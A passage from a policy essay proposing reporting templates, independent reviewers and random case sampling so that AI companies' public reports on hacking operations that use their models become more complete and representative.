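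Common templates would help with omissions. They would also make it easier for companies to compare activity, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. A template for public reports could require the company to mark every other model as named, unknown or withheld. Alder's lawyer could still remove Birch's name, but the report would then have to state that Alder had withheld a name. However, Alder could mark the model "unknown" whenever its evidence fell short of certainty, and nobody outside the company could object.

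An independent reviewer could object if the company shared the evidence in confidence. A reviewer of the GTG-1002 report might have examined the server addresses, checked how Anthropic calculated the 80 to 90%, and published an opinion without revealing the victims or the servers. The reviewer would need to be independent of governments as well as companies. A US bill would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out with AI, according to CyberScoop. That body could demand records that a private reviewer could only request. But the US government has taken a side in the dispute over Chinese models, and its own advisory also needed a reviewer.

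Reviewing published reports would not fix the selection problem, since a company can write accurately about an unrepresentative set of cases. To fix it, the reviewer would have to draw a random sample from all the operations a company had found, including unpublished ones, and record which other models appeared in them. Fifty such cases from each large provider would give a better estimate of how often operators combine models than several hundred cases chosen for being notable.
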